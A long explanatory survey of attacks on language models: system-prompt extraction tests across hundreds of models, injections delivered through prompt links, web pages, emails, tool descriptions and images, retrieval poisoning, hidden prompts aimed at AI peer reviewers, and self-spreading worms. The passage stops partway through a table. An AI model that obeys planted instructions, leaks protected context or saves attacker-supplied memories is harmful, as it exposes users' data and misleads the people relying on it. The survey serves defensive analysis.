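Serpa and colleagues tested models directly rather than finished applications. They included all 363 models that accepted and produced text in the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the code in an adaptive attack with no fixed limit on attempts. The attack counted as successful only if the exact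 code appeared in a response.

The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 86% of those it could test. Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable. The 50 that did not disclose the code included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. In several product lines, one release disclosed the code and the next did not. This happened between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The reverse also occurred, as GPT-5 did not disclose the code but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

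After attacks on the easier models had succeeded, the researcher directed the agent against the rest one at a time, and about 2,700 conversations produced only one more success. Even so, Serpa and colleagues caution that a failed attack does not prove a model robust. They tried a limited set of techniques with one attacking agent, and they did not count partial or encoded leaks. One of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, did leak part of the code. The code also had no meaning, so the test does not show whether a model would leak a patient's record more or less readily.

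The best current models are much harder to extract secrets from than those of 2023. But many applications run on older or cheaper models, and a company that builds on a resistant model today may later switch to a cheaper one without thinking of it as a security decision.

The design of an application can also make extraction harder. Li and colleagues tested an established attack on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less accurate copies when the prompts were longer and more structured, and when the software hid everything except the model's final answer. But some of the longest prompts came from public collections of leaked system prompts, so somebody had apparently extracted those already. An inaccurate or partial copy can also be damaging if it contains sensitive information such as a password.

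### When the data belongs to someone else

The techniques that reveal a system prompt also work on the rest of the context. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an application that retrieves database rows or a PDF for the model to summarise in general terms. A user may be able to get the full rows or text just by asking. This is separate from extracting training data, which the model memorised during training.

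Such a leak can harm other people when the developer puts their data in the attacker's context or gives the model a tool that can fetch it. A customer who tricks an assistant into displaying their own order history gains nothing they could not already see. Kevin Liu embarrassed Microsoft but exposed no other user's data.

In a hypothetical online shop with 50,000 customers, a customer-service assistant answers questions about orders by writing database queries, which the shop's software runs under a database account set aside for the assistant. The system prompt tells the model to look up only the customer who is logged in. An attacker logs in with an ordinary customer account and enters a prompt that gets the model to ignore this rule and write a query for every customer's name, address and order history.

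In one version of the shop, the assistant's database account can read the whole customer table, and only a sentence in the system prompt protects other customers' records from the user. If a malicious prompt leads the assistant to query the whole table, the database returns all 50,000 records, because the query is valid and the account has permission to run it.

In another version, the database account can read only the logged-in customer's record. The attacker enters the same prompt, the model breaks the same rule and writes the same query, and the database returns only the attacker's own record. The injection still succeeds, because the user's text overrides the developer's, but it exposes no other customer's data.

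Restricting the model to a single customer's record works only if the login system supplies the customer's identity. If the model fills in the customer number, an attacker can ask it to use other customers' numbers and work through the table one record at a time. Even the customer's own record might contain information to withhold, such as a fraud investigator's notes or the name of a person who received a gift.

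A more resistant model would give the first shop only limited protection. Suppose the model follows the malicious prompt only once in 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one success is enough to expose all 50,000 records. At the second shop, even 100 successes would expose only the same single record. An attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it is reported with a description of what the model could access. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers design systems assuming that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

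### Prompts that someone else wrote

A user can also enter an attacker's prompt unknowingly. They might copy a "useful prompt" from a forum without reading to the end, or click a link that opens an AI assistant with the text already filled in. Many assistants support such links, which have legitimate uses, such as sharing a question with a colleague.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that contain prompts for AI assistants as covert advertising. Its security researchers reviewed such links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The links were typically behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant saved that instruction to its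 memory, it could favour the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button. Every case involved a real business, and free tools for making the buttons were available as a marketing aid.

Microsoft did not count how many of these attempts worked. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot assistant. It also lists tricking users into pasting a prompt as a way to plant false memories in an assistant, but the campaign it documented used links.

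Security researchers showed in 2026 that the same kind of link could expose private data. In January Microsoft patched Reprompt, an attack on the personal version of Copilot that Varonis Threat Labs had discovered. One click let an attacker take over a user's session and extract data, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* explains that Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded, so the user did not have to press "send".

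Varonis later found a related chain of flaws, SearchLeak, in the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that one click could give an attacker emails, security codes and other content from the victim's mailbox, calendar and stored files. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft has also patched CoSnitch, a third attack on Copilot, which Varonis disclosed in August and which combined malicious links with false memories. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that one crafted link could make Rovo, an assistant from the business software company Atlassian, send out company data until Atlassian fixed the flaw. Researchers discovered all four problems,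 and their findings show what an attacker could have done, but not that anyone lost data this way.

Definitions of prompt injection fit these cases poorly. Serpa and colleagues define "direct" by the channel, so any malicious instruction in the user's message counts as direct, whoever wrote it. The NIST account of indirect injection better fits a victim who clicked a link, but it describes an attacker who has altered a document or other resource that the system reads, whereas here the text goes straight into the user's message. For questions about privacy, classifying these attacks by who wrote the prompt is more useful than classifying them by channel, as with a stranger's document pasted into a chat window.

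Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in a web page or an email, but a prompt from a link reaches the model as the user's own words, which it is trained to follow. The assistant's software is better placed to catch the problem because it can detect that the text came from a link. It can display the text and wait for the user to send it, although this helps only if the user reads it. Microsoft advises people to check where AI links lead, read prompts before pasting them, and look through their assistant's saved memories for entries they do not recognise.

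## Attacks through documents, web pages and other outside data

An indirect prompt injection works only if planted text reaches another person's session through a source such as a web page or an email, so it can fail at several points before it does harm.

### The study that introduced the attack

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, planted instructions in material that a model would read for another user. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

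The researchers tested two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, while Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed. They also built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. These tools returned material the researchers had prepared, so the application never accessed a real mailbox or website.

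Text planted in a web page made Bing Chat get a user to reveal their real name, advertise a fake gift card, summarise search results wrongly and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The chatbot ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a page, apparently because Microsoft filtered only the conversation. In the home-made application, a planted email made the assistant forward the same instructions to the user's contacts, an early sign that injections could spread. The attack worked less well on GitHub Copilot, where instructions in a code package influenced suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs.

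Greshake and colleagues loaded pages from their own computers into Edge so that other people's chatbots would not find the planted text. They therefore showed what a model does with such text, but not whether a search would find it. They did not measure success rates, although they report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

Many of the systems that researchers first attacked as mock-ups now exist as products, including assistants that read users' mail and calendars and coding agents that work through whole projects. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents and divides attacks into seven steps, including persisting between sessions and spreading to other systems. By its count, early attacks on deployed products involved three of these steps and recent ones involved five. Criminals have also begun to try prompt injection.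 *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants.

### From planted text to action

An indirect attack succeeds only if five things happen in order: the attacker places text in a source, the system retrieves that source during somebody's task, the text enters the model's context, the model treats it as an instruction, and the model carries it out in an answer or tool call.

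Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant to find her a plumber. The assistant can search the web and has access to her email. On one plumber's page, somebody has posted a review with instructions for AI assistants to send their users' recent emails to an outside address.

To place the text, the attacker must be able to write to something the system might read. Many sources are meant to accept text from strangers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives product reviews and support tickets as legitimate channels through which an attacker's text can reach a company's knowledge base, where one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The owner of the plumber's site could stop the attack at this stage by checking reviews before they appear, but the homeowner and the company behind her assistant usually have no say in that.

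The system then has to retrieve the page, a step that Greshake and colleagues skipped. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this step on 11 standard document collections. The search never returned a planted text for an ordinary question if the text contained only the attacker's instruction, but it returned the text almost every time when they crafted it to match a particular question. In one test, a single crafted email among many genuine ones on the same subject led a group of GPT-4o agents to send out a user's secret login keys in more than 80% of trials.

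Retrieval therefore protects much better against a careless attacker than against one who knows what people will ask. A search engine is also especially unlikely to return an instruction with no other text around it. But the planted review is on a page about plumbers, so it benefits from that page's existing ranking.

A developer can limit the search to approved sites or screen the results before the model reads them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) built a screen that scores each page for relevance and for signs of planted instructions or search manipulation, and withholds suspicious ones. They set it to withhold no more than 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. The screen removed planted text in a follow-up with 104 cases, but it is still unknown whether it prevents attacks, because the researchers could not confirm that the model had obeyed any of that text even with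 the screen off.

Software usually extracts the text of a retrieved page before adding it to the context, and may pass on only part of it. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections containing six planted instructions, then asked his own AI system about the bins. Text extraction dropped two of the instructions and passed on the other four.

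The text that software extracts from a document can also differ from what a person sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. Both recognised that something about the document was peculiar, yet they also solved a sixth problem that was in the file but invisible on the page. Looking at a document is therefore a poor way to check it for planted text. A developer could pass the model only what a person would see, but an attacker can still plant instructions in the visible text. A homeowner who asks an assistant for help so that she doesn't have to read all the reviews may never see the one that contains the attack.

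Once the text is in the context, the attack succeeds only if the model treats it as an instruction. Whether the model should do so can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked for a summary should treat that sentence as content to summarise, while an agent told to do what the document says should send the report. A filter that examines only the document cannot distinguish the two cases.

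*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2025) provided the first broad measurements of how often models follow injected instructions. The researchers inserted fixed instructions into emails, news articles, tables and answers to programming questions, then tested 25 models on this material. Every model followed some of the instructions. The average attack success rate was 11.8% with one attempt per case, and GPT-4, the most capable model tested, had the highest rate at 31.0%. On text tasks, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they were better at following any instruction.

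Newer models do better against harder attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and major developers. The 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models and could revise their text after each response. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to succeed. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were no longer clearly more vulnerable. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

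Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the percentages also include every participant's failed experiments, and an attacker who has found a text that works can keep using it. The best text against a model with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt may therefore work more often than once in 200 sessions.

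Finally, an attack works only if the system can carry out the injected instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." If the homeowner's assistant can read her mail but not send any, the planted review cannot get it to forward her messages. If the assistant can send mail, it could ask her to confirm each message before sending it, which works if she reads what she is confirming.

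An attack may need no tool call if the attacker only wants a false answer, or if the software that displays the answer acts on it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. Text planted in a cell led the model to include data from other customers' rows in its answer, in a form that the Mac's terminal program treated as a command. The terminal then sent the data out in a network request, without the model calling any tool.

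### The sources an attacker can use

The table shows who can usually write to each kind of source and how the victim becomes involved. This varies by product, and an agent that works in the background may read a source without any request.

| Source | Who can write to it | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or advertisement | Ask a question that leads the system to the page, or ask about a page that is already open |
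| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Ask about their mail, or nothing if the assistant handles new mail automatically |
| Calendar invitation | Usually anyone who knows the address | Ask about upcoming events |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, or anyone who can share a file with the victim | Ask about the document or a subject it covers |
| Code repository | Its maintainers and, on many public projects, anyone who reports a problem or proposes a change | Ask a coding agent to work on the project |
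| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool or passes on an altered copy | Install or connect the tool |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write to the records that the tool returns | Make a request for which the agent uses the tool |
| Image | Anyone who can place a picture where the system will look | Upload it, or send an agent to a page that shows it |

Email and calendar invitations let an attacker target a specific person. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents, using their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address but not their password. The victim typically had to make an everyday request, such as asking about upcoming meetings. The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, which included deleting calendar events, streaming video of the user and opening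 the windows in a flat with connected devices.

Nassi and colleagues rated each threat by its likely impact and practicality, and judged 73% of the threats to be high to critical. They scored a request about recent shared documents as less practical than one about email or meetings, because people make it less often. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injections. Taking such measures into account, the researchers lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium. The ratings are their own judgement and do not count attacks on real users.

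*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract private data by sending an email, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers attacked through it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe another attack on Copilot, through a shared document, that did need the user to reply. Copilot correctly summarised the document, which was about Albert Einstein, and asked whether the summary had helped. Any positive or negative reply led it to save a planted instruction in its long-term memory.

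Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The user asked the agent to deal with a problem someone had reported on a public project. A request planted in the report led the agent to copy information from the user's private projects into a proposed change on the public one, where anyone could read it. The request resembled ordinary work on the reported problem, so a check for actions unrelated to the user's task might well have missed it.

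Tool descriptions differ from the other sources because users choose to install the tools. An agent reads a tool's description to learn what the tool does and how to call it, so it treats the text as guidance from the start. Some agents also accept "skills", packages of written instructions for a type of task. *The Devil is in the Context* describes another case, in which an attacker took a legitimate skill about security practices and added text that people could not see. When a user invoked the altered skill, the text directed Claude to run the attacker's command. A rule restricting untrusted sources would not have helped, because the user had accepted the skill as trusted.

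Tool results can contain text written by third parties even when the tool itself is trustworthy. In Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker's text was in fields such as a customer's message or review. An agent may read dozens of results during one task, and each is another opportunity for an attacker.

Images have become a more important route for attacks now that models can read them. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had some success in using a picture to change the behaviour of a small open model, and Brodt and colleagues cite later attacks through both images and audio. Agents that operate a computer work largely from screenshots, so anything on the screen can enter the context, and an attacker might only need to buy an advert on a page the agent visits. The competition included eight scenarios with such agents, with text planted in places such as sidebars and advertisements.

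Tests of AI systems cover these possibilities unevenly. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine test sets by nine properties, including whether the source was trusted and whether the text was visible. Most of the sets focused on visible, one-off instructions in a single source, and 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of them. A low attack success rate on such a test is weak evidence that a system would resist an altered skill or an attack split across two web pages.

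### How the stages multiply

Rough arithmetic shows why an attack can fail nearly every time and still find a victim. All the figures in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 sessions in which people ask their assistants to find a plumber, after the attacker has posted the review. The system retrieves the page and adds the review to the context in 2% of sessions, which is 200. The model follows the instruction in 1% of those, which is 2. The assistant has the permission it needs in half of those, which leaves one expected compromise:

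10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

Each percentage applies only to the sessions left after the previous stage. The next table also uses invented figures, but with a different attack route and different permissions for the assistants.

| Situation | Text reaches the model | Model follows it | Permission present | Expected compromises in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted review | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
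| Targeted email | 80% | 1% | 50% | 40 |
| Planted review, wider permissions | 2% | 1% | 100% | 2 |
| Targeted email, wider permissions | 80% | 1% | 100% | 80 |

In the second row, the attacker emails 10,000 people who then ask their assistants to go through their inboxes. The attacker no longer depends on a search, so the first percentage rises from 2 to 80. This raises the expected number of victims, even though the model is no easier to fool.

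Wider permissions can at most double the number of compromises here, because half the assistants already had the permission. They can also make each compromise worse, which the table does not measure. An assistant that can read files and make payments exposes more than one that can only send email. Permissions are the factor a developer controls most directly. If an assistant has no way to send anything out, the expected number of stolen emails is zero, whatever the other percentages are.

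An average of one compromise can arise in very different ways. The same model may read the same planted text in session after session, so the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If the instruction has a 1% chance of working in every session, a few scattered victims are likely. But if one planted text in 100 works every time and the other 99 never do, most attackers will get nothing and one will compromise about 100 people. The competition gives some reason to expect the second pattern, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

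### Planted falsehoods

Planted text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. Many organisations connect a model to a retrieval database, a collection of documents that software searches for passages relevant to each question. An attacker who adds a false passage to the database can change the answer even if the model does exactly what the user asked.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of an attack that plants texts in the database a model's answers draw on. The researchers chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. Their attacker could add texts to the database but could not read its contents or send questions to the model. The search had to select a planted text for the chosen question, and the model had to give the false answer after reading it.

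Researchers planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On one set of questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The model reads only the few passages that the search selects, and the planted texts may fill most of those places. An attacker does not need to fill them all. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

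Who could add such texts depends on where the database comes from. Zou and colleagues say that attackers could edit Wikipedia or set up fake news sites, and that an insider could add texts to a company's private collection. They cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than is needed to corrupt a few answers.

NIST's taxonomy classifies this kind of poisoning as indirect prompt injection, but planted falsehoods and planted instructions call for different defences. A model that never obeyed instructions in data would resist the planted review about plumbers but would still repeat a false passage, because it is meant to use the passage. Zou and colleagues also point out that planted instructions are easier to detect. They tested two defences, rewording the user's question and looking for text to which a language model assigns a low probability,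 and neither was enough to stop their attack. Better protection would have to come from controlling who can add documents or from checking one source against another.

A planted instruction can also make a system state something false. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An instruction in the planning notes asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The result looks normal but gives the wrong time, just as it would if someone had put the wrong time in the notes.

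Gong and colleagues compared instructions that sought a plausible error with more obvious ones that sought an unrelated result, testing seven models with three attempts allowed per case. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, the instructions that sought a plausible error succeeded more often against every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed the obvious instructions in 3.2% of cases and those that sought a plausible error in 36.7%.

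## False answers, blocked services and hijacked actions

Planted text can cause minor harm, such as a wrong start time for a workshop, but it can also cause someone's files to be deleted or stop a service from answering at all. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST classify such outcomes by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to deny other people timely and consistent use of a system. In an integrity attack, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. In a privacy attack, the attacker gains unauthorised access to information.

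For direct attacks, the taxonomy adds a category called misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's limits on what the system may do. Early cases mostly involved chatbots giving out forbidden instructions. Brodt and colleagues consider the security impact of these cases limited because people could generally find the same information elsewhere. Misuse is more dangerous when an agent carries out the work itself, as in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code.

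Integrity violations include both false answers and unwanted actions. A false answer does harm only if a person believes it or other software relies on it, while an unwanted action, such as deleting a file, does harm directly.

### Services that stall or go silent

The documented availability attacks are demonstrations. Greshake and colleagues ran several against Bing Chat in 2023. One page contained an instruction to do a lengthy task in the background before answering, and the chatbot often timed out without answering. An instruction on another page made it start every sentence with a reserved token that marks the end of a text, after which it often returned a list of links with no words. A third page contained an instruction not to use the search tool, which often, but not consistently, stopped the chatbot from searching.

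In a subtler test, the planted text made the chatbot replace letters in its search queries with lookalike characters. The queries looked normal but returned useless results. Sometimes the chatbot then invented an answer and cited the irrelevant pages as sources. Greshake and colleagues count this as an availability attack because the false answer was only a side effect, but a user would have had trouble telling it from an integrity attack.

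Lengthy background tasks also use up the operator's computing power, so the target could be the operator rather than the user. Brodt and colleagues list a 2024 study, also a demonstration, in which a direct prompt caused a denial of service in an application built on a language model. An attacker gains little from making a stranger's chatbot time out, but would gain more from disabling an automated spam filter, which Greshake and colleagues mention as a possible target.

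### Slanted answers and missing sources

Greshake and colleagues also planted text telling Bing Chat not to give answers from *The New York Times*. When they asked for the day's US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper itself, the chatbot replied that the paper had lost its credibility. The planted text also affected the chatbot's choice of evidence. Asked to support its claim, it ran searches and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which had nothing to do with the quality of its reporting.

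In other demonstrations, the chatbot slanted its answers on political topics that the planted text had not mentioned, and promoted products without labeling this as advertising. Companies have since tried something similar on real users through the AI-summary links that Microsoft found in email traffic.

There have also been real attempts in court. The technology blog Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a litigant without a lawyer had hidden instructions for AI tools in court filings, then hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that white text on a white background could bias the summary that a judge's AI tool produces. Neither the judge nor the opposing party would see the hidden text, so the opposing party could not respond to it.

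### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The best-documented real attempts to change an AI system's judgement come from academic publishing. Some researchers who review manuscripts for journals and conferences give them to a chatbot, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide instructions in the manuscript. *Are We There Yet?* demonstrated the method in December 2024. The software that prepared a paper for an AI reviewer extracted the hidden text along with the visible text, and the model then gave highly positive feedback with little criticism.

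The following year, Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* describes instructions in white text to give only positive comments. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China, according to the copy of Nikkei's report in the AI Incident Database, *'Positive review only'* (2025).

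Some commentators defended the practice as protection against reviewers who break the rules. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected this defence in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. They compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer should not accept it.

The practice has continued. In November, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, had found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, but Brown found it by searching the file for the word "ignore". Jones's *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (2026) describes another paper that still contained its instructions when a Taylor & Francis biomechanics journal published it in October. The publisher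 retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

These papers show that people tried to influence reviews, but a hidden instruction may never have reached a chatbot. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested what happens when one does. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with a short passage praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with one criticising it and asking for low scores. The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured acceptance for five of the models.

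| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Unfavourable injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Human reviewers had rated the same papers favourably 43% of the time. Several models already gave such favourable ratings that an author had almost nothing to gain from an injection, so the fall to zero is better evidence of how much control the planted text had. Llama and DeepSeek barely reacted, but they also gave scores that were not on the review form in 56% and 70% of cases, so they were probably poor at following any instructions rather than good at resisting the planted ones.

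Keuper placed the injection directly before the paper's text, so the scores do not show whether hidden text in a PDF would reach the model. In his separate test of this, white or tiny text reached ChatGPT and tools that read the text stored in the file, but not Google's Gemini website or a tool that worked from an image of the page.

That difference may explain one of two smaller tests in which hidden prompts had little effect. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), a commentary on the Nikkei cases, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The commentary links to a Gemini conversation, so the model may never have received the hidden text. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes the other test, in which one of the real hidden prompts was added to papers given to GPT-4o. The model did not follow the request to leave out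 negatives, and its ratings were already very high without the prompt.

The strongest evidence that hidden text affects real reviews comes from the ICML 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper for language models to include two particular phrases in their review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. In tests before the submission deadline, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

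The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They estimated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review. The method only catches people who paste a model's output more or less directly, so actual use was probably higher. Instructions that the reviewers had not seen therefore changed the wording of hundreds of real reviews, but a model might be more likely to add a harmless phrase than to raise a score.

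ICML rejected 497 papers because a designated reviewer for each submission had broken the rule. Later in 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large conference, also used hidden prompts. Computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision after finding the same kind of text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

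Removing hidden text would not make AI reviewers reliable. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science or adding any instruction, raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini. The strongest version, which an editor would struggle to tell from ordinary polishing, had an attack success rate of about 38% and cost about a dollar per paper.

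### From words to actions

The effect of an injection depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's output. Suppose the tenant's landlord adds a paragraph to his email in which he claims that she has agreed to pay an extra £200 and tells her assistant to settle the matter.

If the assistant has no tools for acting on the claim, it can only repeat the claim in its summary, and the tenant may notice that she never agreed to pay. If it can send email, it might confirm the agreement in her name, which could count against her in a later dispute. If it can make payments, she might lose the money before she has read anything. The paragraph and the model are the same in each case, so the difference in harm comes from what the software does with the model's output.

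Researchers have demonstrated most kinds of harmful action. Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to delete calendar events, and the researchers who caused a denial of service also altered a database table. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits that targeted Copilot, which could by then work on whole projects. Text in a GitHub issue led Copilot to add a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, to a program. The backdoor could pass a human check of the code, and everyone who later used the program would have been a victim.

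Brodt and colleagues regard running code as the most severe outcome. An attacker who can run code does not need a separate tool for each purpose, because the code can do whatever the assistant's account on that computer allows. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-using version of Claude and the coding agent Devin, a web page led the agent to run ordinary malware. The attacker could then control the malware without the model, so clearing the planted text from the context would not have removed the malware.

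Prompt injection has led an AI agent to pay out real money at least once. The Freysa agent released its prize pool on the 482nd attempt, but this was not theft because the game invited players to try to win it.

Brodt and colleagues also cite aixbt, an AI agent for cryptocurrency that lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, in March 2025. According to the headline of one news report they cite, the agent was "scammed" into sending the money. Another report's headline attributes the loss to a hacker who gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, which would make the case closer to an ordinary break-in.

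### Instructions that persist and spread

An attacker can make an injection last beyond a single conversation. Text planted in an email or document can affect the system again whenever someone asks a question that makes the system retrieve it, which Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence. In retrieval-independent persistence, the attack makes the assistant save the instruction to its long-term memory, which the software adds to later conversations whatever their subject.

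Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an early version of the memory attack in a chat application they had built. Planted text made the model save part of the attack as a note. They then reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read the note and followed the attacker's instructions again, which in this harmless test were to talk like a pirate.

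In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a more flexible version against ChatGPT. A web page led ChatGPT to save an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub. An attacker could then change what ChatGPT did by editing that page, long after the victim had visited the original site. The companies behind the AI-summary links also wanted a lasting effect, but they asked only for a preference.

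An injection can also spread if a compromised assistant copies it into something other assistants read. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a mock email system in 2023. Brodt and colleagues list three later demonstrations of worms that spread this way. Morris II (2024) copied itself into outgoing emails, Prompt Infection (2024) passed between agents working together, and AgentHopper (2025) moved between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

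Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each compromised one infects. In an invented example, an assistant sends the instruction to 200 contacts. Of these, 10% have an assistant that reads their incoming mail, and 2% of those assistants obey:

200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4

If each infection causes fewer than one more on average, the worm soon dies out. If each infection reaches 20 assistants and 20% of them obey, it causes four more, and the fifth round adds 1,024 victims if the contact lists do not overlap. A defence could therefore stop a worm without blocking every attempt, unless most of the contacts use an assistant that the worm's prompt reliably fools.

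### What the promptware count measures

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, argued that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware, which they call promptware. Persistence and spread are central to their argument. They adapt the "kill chain", a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to break cyberattacks into stages. The last column below shows how many of their 36 cases reached each stage, according to their case-by-case table.

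| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
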